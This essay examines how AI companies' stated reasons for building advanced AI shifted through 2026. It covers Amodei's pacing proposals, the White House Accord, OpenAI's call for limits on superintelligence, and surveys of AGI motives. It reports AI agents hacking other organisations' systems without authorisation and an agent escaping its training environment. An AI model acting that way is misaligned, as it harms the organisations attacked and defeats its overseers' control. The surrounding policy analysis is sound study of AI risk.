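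### Prosperity in the late-2026 figures

Most people get most of their income from work, so wages are a sensible place to look for signs of universal prosperity. According to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026), employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. That put 2026 on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees received less than half. Each percentage point is worth more than $300 billion a year, or about $2,000 per employee.

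Labour's share has been falling, with interruptions, since about 1970, so it would be a mistake to blame AI for most of the decline. Economists have attributed it to foreign competition, weaker unions, the growing power of large companies and earlier kinds of automation, among other things. The measure leaves out what self-employed people earn. It also doesn't show that workers became poorer, because a smaller share of a growing economy can still be more money.

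The layoffs that companies blame on AI are still few. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 of them between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month. The count could be too high, because executives may credit AI for cuts they would have made anyway, which sounds better to investors than falling sales. It could also be too low, because it misses companies that quietly stop hiring, say, junior designers. Goldman does see AI weighing on jobs in graphic design, marketing, customer service and parts of the technology industry.

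Goldman also estimated that construction employment tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend. This is the best evidence for one of the promises the partners made at the Stargate announcement, although it covers every company's data centres. By Goldman's figures, building AI had created more jobs in the United States than companies said AI had eliminated. But the construction jobs end when the building work does, and they don't help a customer service worker in another state who has lost a job.

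None of these figures measures what people gain by using AI. Someone who gets good medical advice from a free assistant is better off, but neither wages nor gross domestic income will reflect it. That gain may be large, especially where doctors are scarce. But if labour's share of income keeps falling, more of the income from AI will go to shareholders, and everyone else will depend more on low prices, tax-funded support and gifts. Altman's 2021 plan specified a 2.5 percent tax and who would receive the money, but in *Our principles* he wrote only that governments "may need to consider new economic models".

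## Autumn 2026: the same reasons used to argue for a slower pace

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued for slowing down AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). In the same essay, he repeated the case for AI that he had made two years earlier, writing that it could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years and greatly speed up economic growth. Cures also mattered to him personally, because his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he had survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years earlier.

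### From disclosure to a slower pace

In January, Amodei had thought that nobody could stop powerful AI or even slow it substantially, because other companies and authoritarian countries would carry on developing it. *The Adolescence of Technology* mapped the risks of powerful AI, whose benefits he had described in 2024. He predicted a turbulent period that would "test who we are as a species" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). At that stage he mainly wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and controls on chip exports.

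By June, Amodei wanted binding rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explained that Anthropic had asked only for disclosure because rules written too early could have missed the real dangers. He now thought the dangers were clear, mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how much AI could threaten computer security. He proposed regulating powerful models like aircraft, with independent testers checking each one for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. He said AI might eventually need stricter rules, like those for nuclear materials, but he didn't want to "get ahead of ourselves".

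A company could obey such a law and still improve its models as fast as it liked, provided each one passed. Amodei was more worried about delays to the benefits. Drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he wanted regulators to prepare for many more and better drugs.

Two developments had changed Amodei's mind by September. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. He feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could move too fast for people to understand and control the results.

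The other development was an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with the same faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

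The worries about fast progress and unsafe models are much stronger together. Fast progress would be welcome if the models were reliably safe, and a harmless failure would be less alarming if much more capable models were decades away. Amodei's forecast assumes that companies won't fix the faults in the meantime, which may be too pessimistic. But the forecast can be checked, because it implies that such an attack will be possible by September 2027.

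### The three steps

Amodei called his proposal "pacing the frontier". Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

| Step | What it involves | Who has to agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts get about as much access as an employee, check safety practices and report incidents | Each company. Anthropic committed itself immediately |
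| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies adopt common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress | Rival companies, with government support |
| Global coordination | Democracies seek agreements with authoritarian states and ways to verify them | The United States, China and other governments |

Amodei borrowed the idea of embedded evaluators from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank alongside its staff. Although evaluators don't slow the work by themselves, they make a promise to slow down more believable, because a rival could otherwise suspect that the work was continuing in secret.

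The second step is legally difficult because competition law generally stops rival companies from agreeing to hold back their products, as such agreements usually hurt customers. Amodei therefore wants the government's help. He also writes that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. If every company slowed down equally, the leaders would keep their lead, which should make the plan easier for Anthropic to accept than for a competitor trying to catch up.

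### Why not in 2023?

Amodei still thinks the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 open letter "made little sense". He asks what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception. In his view, studying them to learn about the dangers of powerful AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of information about what goes wrong. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability.

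This is close to Bostrom's advice to develop AGI quickly and then pause before releasing it. The argument is good for laboratory research, but the people who wanted a pause in 2023 also wanted time for governments to act. In June 2026 Amodei complained that Congress can take several years to pass a law and that early government measures were at least a year behind the technology. An extra six months might have helped, if legislators had used them. One of his reasons for slowing down in 2026 is that the public needs time to deliberate, and deliberation didn't require better models.

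The argument also includes no criterion for when to stop waiting for better models to study. Researchers will presumably learn even more from next year's models than from this year's, and next year's will also be more dangerous. Amodei's plan depends on his judgement that today's models are advanced enough to learn from but not yet capable of causing a catastrophe.

### Slower, but not stopped

In his November sequel, Amodei wrote that a law on frontier AI should include risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a power to pace the most advanced models. He had previously wanted the government to be able to block only releases to customers, but now he also wanted it to be able to stop a company from training a dangerous model or using it internally.

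The speed limit is the most original of these. AI companies already use AI for routine work, such as writing code that filters data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor without anyone understanding how. Amodei suggests separating the two with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. This rule would avoid the need to decide exactly how much automation is too much, though someone would still have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable.

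Amodei still rejects stopping, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But as he had pointed out in January, rivals who would carry on while others stopped would also carry on while others slowed down. He argues that the United States is far enough ahead to slow down, and can protect its lead with export controls while it seeks an agreement with China. He also welcomed a hotline on AI incidents that the White House had set up with Beijing.

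He wants an extra year or two for safety work, but he writes that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A slowdown of that length would use up the whole lead unless export controls slowed China too, or China agreed to slow down. The third step of his plan, which he expects to be difficult, therefore looks necessary to give researchers the time he says they need.

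Slowing down can be consistent with wanting cures. On Bostrom's figures, about 5 percent of the people alive today would die during a two-year delay. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, the delay is still worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk to below about 16 percent. A person who wants AI only to lengthen lives could therefore support Amodei's plan, but only if safety researchers used the time well.

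### The White House Accord

President Trump wanted the industry to go faster. On 29 September 2026, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (by then part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

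The accord asks companies that train or deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including whether it hacks into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

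The companies had an obvious reason to mention hacking. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

The four layers could expose a company that was ignoring its own safety rules, but a company could satisfy all four while developing AI at any speed. The accord also creates no legal duties, though it says lawmakers may eventually want to turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up his terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

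Those involved disagreed about how much they had achieved. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Huang said that trust and innovation do not conflict, and that trust is earned through safety.

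Zuckerberg and Huang gave a commercial reason for safety, which is that people are more likely to use products they trust. This gives companies a strong incentive to fix faults that customers can see, but a much weaker one to reduce a small chance of catastrophe, because a company can earn its customers' trust for years before anything goes wrong. Huang also sells chips to companies that are racing one another, so a slower race could reduce his sales.

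### Empowerment as a reason for limits

On 30 November, hours after Amodei published his sequel, OpenAI proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Brockman wrote that AI should maximise human empowerment and keep people in control of the future. They gave this as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit superintelligence.

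The two halves fit together if greater capability empowers people only up to a point. A more capable assistant lets people do more until they can no longer understand or correct what it does. After that, making it more intelligent takes decisions away from them. Altman and Brockman thought this could happen even with a perfectly aligned system, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

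That goes further than Altman's 2025 plan to solve alignment and then spread superintelligence widely. Even if a perfectly aligned system would leave people in control if they wanted that, they would have no way to check that it was doing so. They might also value making their own decisions, as an adult may resent a guardian who always chooses well.

OpenAI looks at AI through commercial, national and human "lenses". Through the commercial lens, it favours competition because competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. Through the national lens, it recognises that countries increasingly see the most capable systems as vital to their security. Neither lens gives an obvious reason for limits, and both give companies and governments reasons to resist them. The case for limits rests on the human lens, which focuses on whether people keep their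 freedom and their say over the future.

One of OpenAI's two principles is that the limits should loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The other is that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold of capability. These principles don't determine what to do when the lenses conflict. Because the limits are relative to people, better AI would also raise the limit on AI if "human abilities" includes what people can do with AI's help.

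To measure capability, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Suppose a text has N words, and the model gave the word that actually came i-th a probability of pᵢ. Then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

If the model gives every correct word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A lower score is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other tests.

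Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and usually falls smoothly as models improve, which makes it useful for tracking progress. But Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI scientist who proposed using it, acknowledges that it is hard to compare between companies and doesn't measure what a model gains by reasoning step by step. Faisal adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published scores, because they come from the company's internal code. The score is also a poor way to compare AI with people, because by 2022 language models were already better than people at guessing the next word but far worse at almost everything else.

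Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its own future. This is a real concession, because in 2023 OpenAI had said it did not think stopping forever was desirable. But they did not say what chance of losing control would be too high. A company that put that chance at 10 percent could proceed without breaking the promise, since it would still expect to keep control.

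Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI's essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education, goes further in *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's essay. He calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is unfair to the first limit, which would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does, because a model could fail that test. But the proposal doesn't limit anyone until somebody specifies the test and a consequence for failing it.

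### What the companies did

Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators when Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. A commenter on the post noted that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

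OpenAI stopped more of its work, but for less time. In August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in training and testing its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment. Altman and Brockman said this came "at a real competitive cost", and argued that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind.

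OpenAI kept launching products during the September pause, including a new personal assistant on 29 September. That day, as Basu noted, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings some months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in August OpenAI dismantled the team that assessed whether its models were too dangerous. OpenAI had just said that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking abilities in one of them.

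OpenAI also kept its goal of building an automated AI researcher, which would add to the acceleration that had frightened Amodei. It restated the goal in *Building standards for the next phase of AI* on 21 September, the day after the pause began, alongside the aim of finding ways to keep people in the self-improvement loop.

### How much time a delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although the group thought this figure was slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

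The effect is so small because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff can keep running experiments and improving their methods, so the next model starts later but can be better. Other companies also keep working. A short delay may still be valuable if Anthropic uses it to make the model harder to steal, because that benefit doesn't depend on when dangerous capabilities arrive.

Lifland's group expected much more from waiting periods, because they interrupt the process by which each model speeds up work on the next. Its median estimates were:

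| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days, throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version on its own as an experiment. That wait is less than a quarter of the minimum that Amodei would require of everyone by law, which makes sense given that Anthropic's rivals don't wait at all. The estimates come from one group's model, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. But even the longer waiting period falls well short of the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

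### The case for an international slowdown

Lifland's main disagreement with Amodei is about how much time safety requires. Amodei believes that with the right choices, people can make the risks "very small". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and says that Anthropic's strategy depends on this claim. If careful work can't make superintelligence safe in the time available, leading the race in order to set a good example makes little sense.

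The AI Futures Project thinks researchers will need many years to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI's help. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland concludes that making the risk very small probably requires an international agreement. The group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. The pause would allow more time and show China that the United States was serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing and look for ways to slow China down.

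This plan takes the danger more seriously than Amodei's, but its two halves conflict. A pause during negotiations would use up some of the lead the United States would need if they failed, and China might prolong the talks for that reason. The group could reply that a lead of 6 to 12 months is too short to make superintelligence safe, so giving up part of it for a chance of a longer delay is worthwhile. That reply is convincing if the safety work takes many years, but the lead is much more valuable if the work takes only one or two, as Amodei hopes.

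The two also disagree about what a government should limit. Amodei would block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which an inspector could measure without judging how dangerous a model is. He still supports giving the government power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

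Governments had begun to discuss common rules by the time the two companies published their November essays. Constantin reports that in September Altman asked the United Nations Security Council for shared standards on frontier AI. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must keep control of AI. Neither appeal included a pause like Lifland's.

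### Consent and commercial motives

Some critics cared more about who had the right to decide on a delay than about how long it should last. In early September, *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (Torres, 2026) accused AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent while claiming to respect democracy. Anthropic's Amodei later acknowledged that society must have a say in how people use AI, and wrote that a slower pace would allow time for public debate. OpenAI's Altman and Brockman also later wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

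Anthropic and OpenAI chose the length of their own pauses that autumn, and the accord was an agreement between a president and six executives, so society had not decided any of these measures. Amodei's proposed law would better address Torres's criticism, because elected legislators would have to pass it and a public agency could overrule a company. Amodei also wants states to remain able to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. That is some evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic wants regulation mainly to protect itself, since a company with that aim would prefer one weak national law that replaced all the others.

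The companies had commercial interests at stake. Quartz described Amodei's January essay as partly a "positioning statement", and The Decoder noted that Anthropic had filed a draft for its sale of shares in the same month he published his June essay. A company that warns about powerful AI also tells investors that its product is powerful. Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it kept warning people even when critics accused it of hype or of trying to control its regulators. A six-week delay shortly after selling shares to the public is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, though Anthropic, given its reputation for caution, may also gain customers and staff from the delay.

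Altman faced more ridicule. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, wished there were "someone who could do something about it". Altman can slow OpenAI down, and did so for eleven days in September. He answers that a company that slows down alone loses ground to less careful ones. He used almost the same argument in 2015 to justify building AI at all, and now uses it to ask for limits that would apply to everyone.

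## What text comparisons and surveys show about the shift

Founders have written so much about AI that a determined reader could find a pair of quotations, like those from Altman's 2015 email and his 2026 essay, to support almost any story. A fairer test is to choose the texts before reading them, for example by taking the same form every year or every project that meets a definition. Several people have done something like this, and their results support only part of the story that the famous quotations suggest.

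### The same box on the same form

*The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the mission statements in OpenAI's annual tax returns for 2016 to 2024.

| Tax year | What OpenAI wants to do | Openness | Financial return | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 and 2017 | "Advance digital intelligence" | Share plans and capabilities openly | "Unconstrained" by any need for it | Help the world build "safe AI technology" |
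| 2018 to 2020 | The same | Not mentioned | The same | The same |
| 2021 | "Build general-purpose artificial intelligence" | Not mentioned | The same | Develop and deploy safe AI itself |
| 2022 and 2023 | The same | Not mentioned | The same | Also build AI that "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | "Ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

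OpenAI dropped its reference to openness first, in its tax return for 2018, the year it wrote in its charter that it expected to publish less. It kept its claim to be free from the need to generate a financial return much longer. OpenAI made that claim in its 2016 application for tax exemption, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, and repeated it in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, four years after it had created a company to attract investors.

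The word "safely" appeared only in OpenAI's returns for 2022 and 2023. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, writes that it was in every earlier filing, but before 2022 OpenAI had used only "safe", to describe the technology. The 2024 version also dropped the aim of distributing AI's benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible. This received less attention, although it changed OpenAI's promise to its beneficiaries, since a technology can benefit all of humanity while benefiting some people far more than others.

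AGI did not appear by name until the return for 2024, six years after it appeared in the charter. The form therefore shows when OpenAI changed its official answer, which may be years after it changed its thinking. The return's year is also misleading, because Altman signed it on 17 November 2025, about three weeks after the company's restructuring. However, OpenAI (2024) had already used the short mission in a blog post in December 2024.

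Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies how nonprofits answer to the public, drew attention to the missing word. He says the changes "explicitly signal" that OpenAI puts profits ahead of product safety (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). He acknowledges that the restructuring agreement has safety conditions, including a committee that can halt a release. But he expects it will be hard to hold directors accountable for safety when neither the nonprofit's mission nor the company's mentions it.

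Gioino quotes OpenAI as saying that it "rephrased" its mission and that the goal of benefiting humanity stayed the same. OpenAI also said that it planned to achieve the mission "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI", a phrase from its 2019 announcement of the for-profit company. On this account, safety has moved from the mission to the method. That is a real change, because an organisation can usually change its methods more easily than its mission.

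OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 is weak evidence that OpenAI has stopped caring about safety. The return drops "safely" from the mission, but a longer description of the year's work still refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity" as the reason for setting up a safety committee. The return also covers only the nonprofit, which reported one employee and about $7.6 million in grants, and not the company that trains the models. OpenAI had added "safely" in the return for 2022, the year it released ChatGPT, and neither the addition nor the removal is much evidence of how carefully it acted.

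The mission box also omits most of the reasons OpenAI has given elsewhere. No version mentions Google, China, cures or economic growth. Humanity is the beneficiary in every version, but the conditions OpenAI placed on itself changed.

### Counting what projects said their AGI was for

Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, tried to find every active project to build AGI and found 45. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) repeated the exercise in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* and found 72. They searched earlier surveys, an AGI journal, conference proceedings and the web, and for the second survey they added Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, where programmers share code. They counted a project as active if it had posted any visible update in the previous three years.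 They left out groups that worked only on deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, unless those groups said explicitly that they were trying to build AGI.

The researchers then sorted each project's public statements about what its AGI was for, and a project could have several goals. Solving human problems, such as poverty and disease, counted as a humanitarian goal. Building AGI as an intellectual achievement, or using it to pursue knowledge, counted as an intellectual goal. Even a company that was obviously trying to sell something counted as seeking profit only if it said so.

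Because the second search was wider, the researchers also added the projects that they had missed in 2017 and recoded the old ones. This gives two versions of 2017 to compare with 2020:

| Stated goal | 2017, projects found at the time (45) | 2017, with projects found later (70) | 2020 (72) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanitarian | 19 (42%) | 33 (47%) | 38 (53%) |
| Intellectual | 23 (51%) | 28 (40%) | 26 (36%) |
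| Profit | 1 (2%) | 4 (6%) | 3 (4%) |
| Could not be determined | 10 (22%) | 17 (24%) | 18 (25%) |

The share of projects with intellectual goals fell by about 4 percentage points from 2017 to 2020. The original 2017 list and the 2020 list show a 15-point drop, but about 11 of those points come from searching in more places. The share with humanitarian goals rose by 11 points between the same lists, and a little over half of that rise is real change.

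The wider search made such a difference because it found more companies, which give different reasons from universities. In 2020, 26 of the 45 corporate projects stated humanitarian goals, while 12 of the 15 academic projects stated intellectual ones. Existing projects rarely changed their stated goals. When Fitzgerald and colleagues checked the earlier survey's entries, they found only four such changes made by the projects themselves. Meanwhile, the number of academic projects fell from 21 to 15, and the number in private companies rose from 32 to 39.

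So at least in those three years, the shift from curiosity to public benefit came more from a change in who was building AGI than from builders changing their minds. The same may be partly true of the longer history. Turing was writing for other academics, who accept curiosity as a reason, while Altman and Amodei have to persuade customers, investors and officials.

The surveys can't show how sincere the stated goals were. Only three projects gave profit as a goal, although 45 belonged to companies, and three corporate projects explicitly rejected it. Classifying the goals also required judgement. The researchers coded DeepMind's stated goal of helping with climate change as humanitarian because DeepMind had presented climate change as a challenge for humanity, but they conceded that DeepMind might have meant to protect nature for its own sake. Each project also counts once, so a hobbyist's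 project on GitHub has the same weight as OpenAI, although the largest project had more than 100 times as many staff as the smallest.

No project said it wanted AGI for military advantage, and Fitzgerald and colleagues found no sign of a government pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes. This is evidence that the race argument came mainly from politicians and a few prominent founders at that stage, although a secret programme would not appear in public sources. The surveys are much less informative about the argument that a careful group should build AGI before a careless one, because the researchers asked what each AGI was for, not why that particular group should build it. They therefore had no category for OpenAI's founding reason.

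There appears to be no later count of this kind. These surveys predate ChatGPT, so they can't show whether the talk since then of cures, abundance and personal empowerment has spread beyond a few famous companies. A new survey would also need different rules for what to count, since hundreds of companies now build products on general-purpose models and could plausibly say they work on AGI.

### Reasons in research papers

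Research papers are a useful comparison because researchers write them mainly to persuade other researchers. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) analyses the 100 most cited papers from two leading machine-learning conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The team read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and labelled more than 3,500 sentences with the values they expressed.

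Of the 100 papers, 68 did not mention any societal need. Another 17 mentioned one without explaining how the research would help, 11 gave a partial explanation, and 4 gave a rigorous one. Only two papers mentioned that the work might do harm. The papers mostly recommended their work for its performance, which 96 of them mentioned, or for qualities such as generalisation, efficiency and novelty. The share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24 percent in 2008 and 2009 to 55 percent a decade later.

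The later papers appeared at about the same time as OpenAI's charter, which promised to benefit all of humanity. The contrast between them doesn't show that the charter was insincere or that researchers didn't care about society. A paper about a faster training method can be useful without a paragraph on poverty, and reviewers might have seen one as padding. People give the reasons their readers expect, as they did when the military funded research in the 1960s.

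The sample has other limits. It covers machine learning in general rather than AGI, and the most cited papers may be unlike the rest. Birhane and colleagues agreed with one another fairly well on whether a paper mentioned a social need or a harm, but only moderately on which values it expressed. They also argue that researchers define values such as efficiency in ways that favour people who are already powerful, a claim that depends much more on interpretation than the counts do. In 2020, one of the two conferences began to require a statement on broader impacts. A later sample would probably discuss society more, but partly because of this rule.

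*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) covers many more papers, and more recent ones, in less depth. It used lists of telltale words to search 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 for ten values, including performance, openness and effects on society. In AI-related fields, seven of the ten became more common. This could mean that researchers came to care more about these things, but because abstracts advertise papers, it is at least as likely that researchers learned to promote their work better. Birhane and colleagues also tested automatic labelling and found that it favoured values that are easy to spot and missed those expressed more subtly. Neither study can show whether researchers' reasons for wanting AGI changed.

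### Shared visions of the future

Other scholars study how builders of AI describe the future, often using the idea of a "sociotechnical imaginary" from Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who study science and society. The term means a shared vision of a desirable future that technology could bring about, which powerful institutions promote until people take it for granted. Jasanoff and Kim developed the idea by comparing nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. The two countries had similar reactors, but American officials mostly presented themselves as keeping a dangerous technology under control, while South Korean officials presented nuclear power as a way to build a strong modern nation.

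Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, applies this idea to Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published within weeks of each other in 2024. Barkett identifies four rhetorical moves in both:

| Move | How it works | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-exemption | The writer criticises prophecy and then prophesies | Amodei says he dislikes AI leaders who sound like prophets, then predicts the end of most diseases |
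| Teleological naturalisation | AGI appears as the next stage of history and not as a choice | Altman places an Intelligence Age after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages |
| Qualified acknowledgment | The writer admits a danger but doesn't let it change the conclusion | Altman concedes that the story will not be "entirely positive", then calls the upside tremendous |
| Implicit indispensability | The future seems to need the company, although the writer barely mentions it | Amodei names Anthropic only twice in about 10,000 words |

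Barkett argues that competitors have good reason to sound different, so the similarity must come partly from the position their companies share. Barkett concedes that imitation and shared market pressures may explain some of the similarity. The argument is plausible, but two essays of the same type from the same autumn are a very small sample. Barkett also has no comparison group, and an essay by the head of a drug company, or by a campaigner against AI, might well contain the same four moves.

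The bottlenecks Amodei listed are why he predicted a century of biological progress in 5 to 10 years rather than in one year, so the claim that his caveats don't affect his argument is too strong. Barkett also suggests that such visions make alternatives unthinkable, including development at a different pace. But two years later, Amodei was asking for a slower pace and Altman for limits on superintelligence. The fourth move has held up better, since both men's companies would still be building the technology under the rules they proposed.

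Investors explain these essays more simply, saying that grand predictions raise a company's value. Barkett accepts this but thinks it is incomplete, because the essays also help create the authority their writers already seem to have. That may be true, but showing it would require evidence of how readers responded, and Barkett studied only the texts.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, makes a broader accusation. Ordinary hype fails when a product disappoints, but "deep hype" can keep investors excited for years because its promises concern a future too distant and vague for anyone to check. Altman's forecast of superintelligence in "a few thousand days" fits this description well, but Amodei's October 2024 forecast, which gives a range of years, and OpenAI's dated goals for automated research fit it badly. AI has also made enough progress since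 then, especially in mathematics, that it is no longer reasonable to treat general AI mainly as a fiction that attracts money.

The paper is theoretical. Belsunces Gonçalves describes the evidence only as a series of statements and documents from leaders in the field, with no rule for choosing them, so the paper has the same weakness as a collection of famous quotations. Belsunces Gonçalves also links AGI hype to longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously, and says that this view helps to justify extreme risks. Bostrom's 2003 argument about future generations instead supports waiting.

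Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to the goal itself. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. For example, people who use the same word may wrongly think they agree, and researchers may put off deciding what a system is for by saying it will be general. In another trap, the "goal lottery", researchers adopt a goal because of money or luck, even though it has little scientific or social merit. The paper's example is OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is based on economically valuable work. They want researchers to pursue several specific goals and to let more kinds of people choose them.

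This is a strong objection to using AGI as a scientific measure, but a weaker one to building general systems, because systems that weren't designed for one particular problem have now solved famous problems in mathematics. The proposed replacement is also vague. If researchers need a single goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is barely more specific than the mission on OpenAI's tax return. Their paper is an argument, not a survey, so it can't show how many researchers agree with them.

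### What the promised beneficiaries expect

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, asked researchers about AGI as a goal. Its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (March 2025) reports that 77 percent of respondents gave systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits priority over the direct pursuit of AGI. But 70 percent opposed halting AGI research until people could fully control it. Public ownership of AGI, even if a private company developed it, had the support of 82 percent, though no leading company has proposed it. The 475 respondents were mostly academics who chose to take part, so the survey is weak evidence of what people at those companies think.

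The public expects much less from AI than experts do. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, April 2025) compared survey answers from more than 5,000 American adults and about 1,000 experts who had taken part in AI conferences, all collected in the second half of 2024.

| Expectation | Experts | US adults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
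| AI will be good for medical care | 84% | 44% |
| AI will be good for the economy | 69% | 21% |
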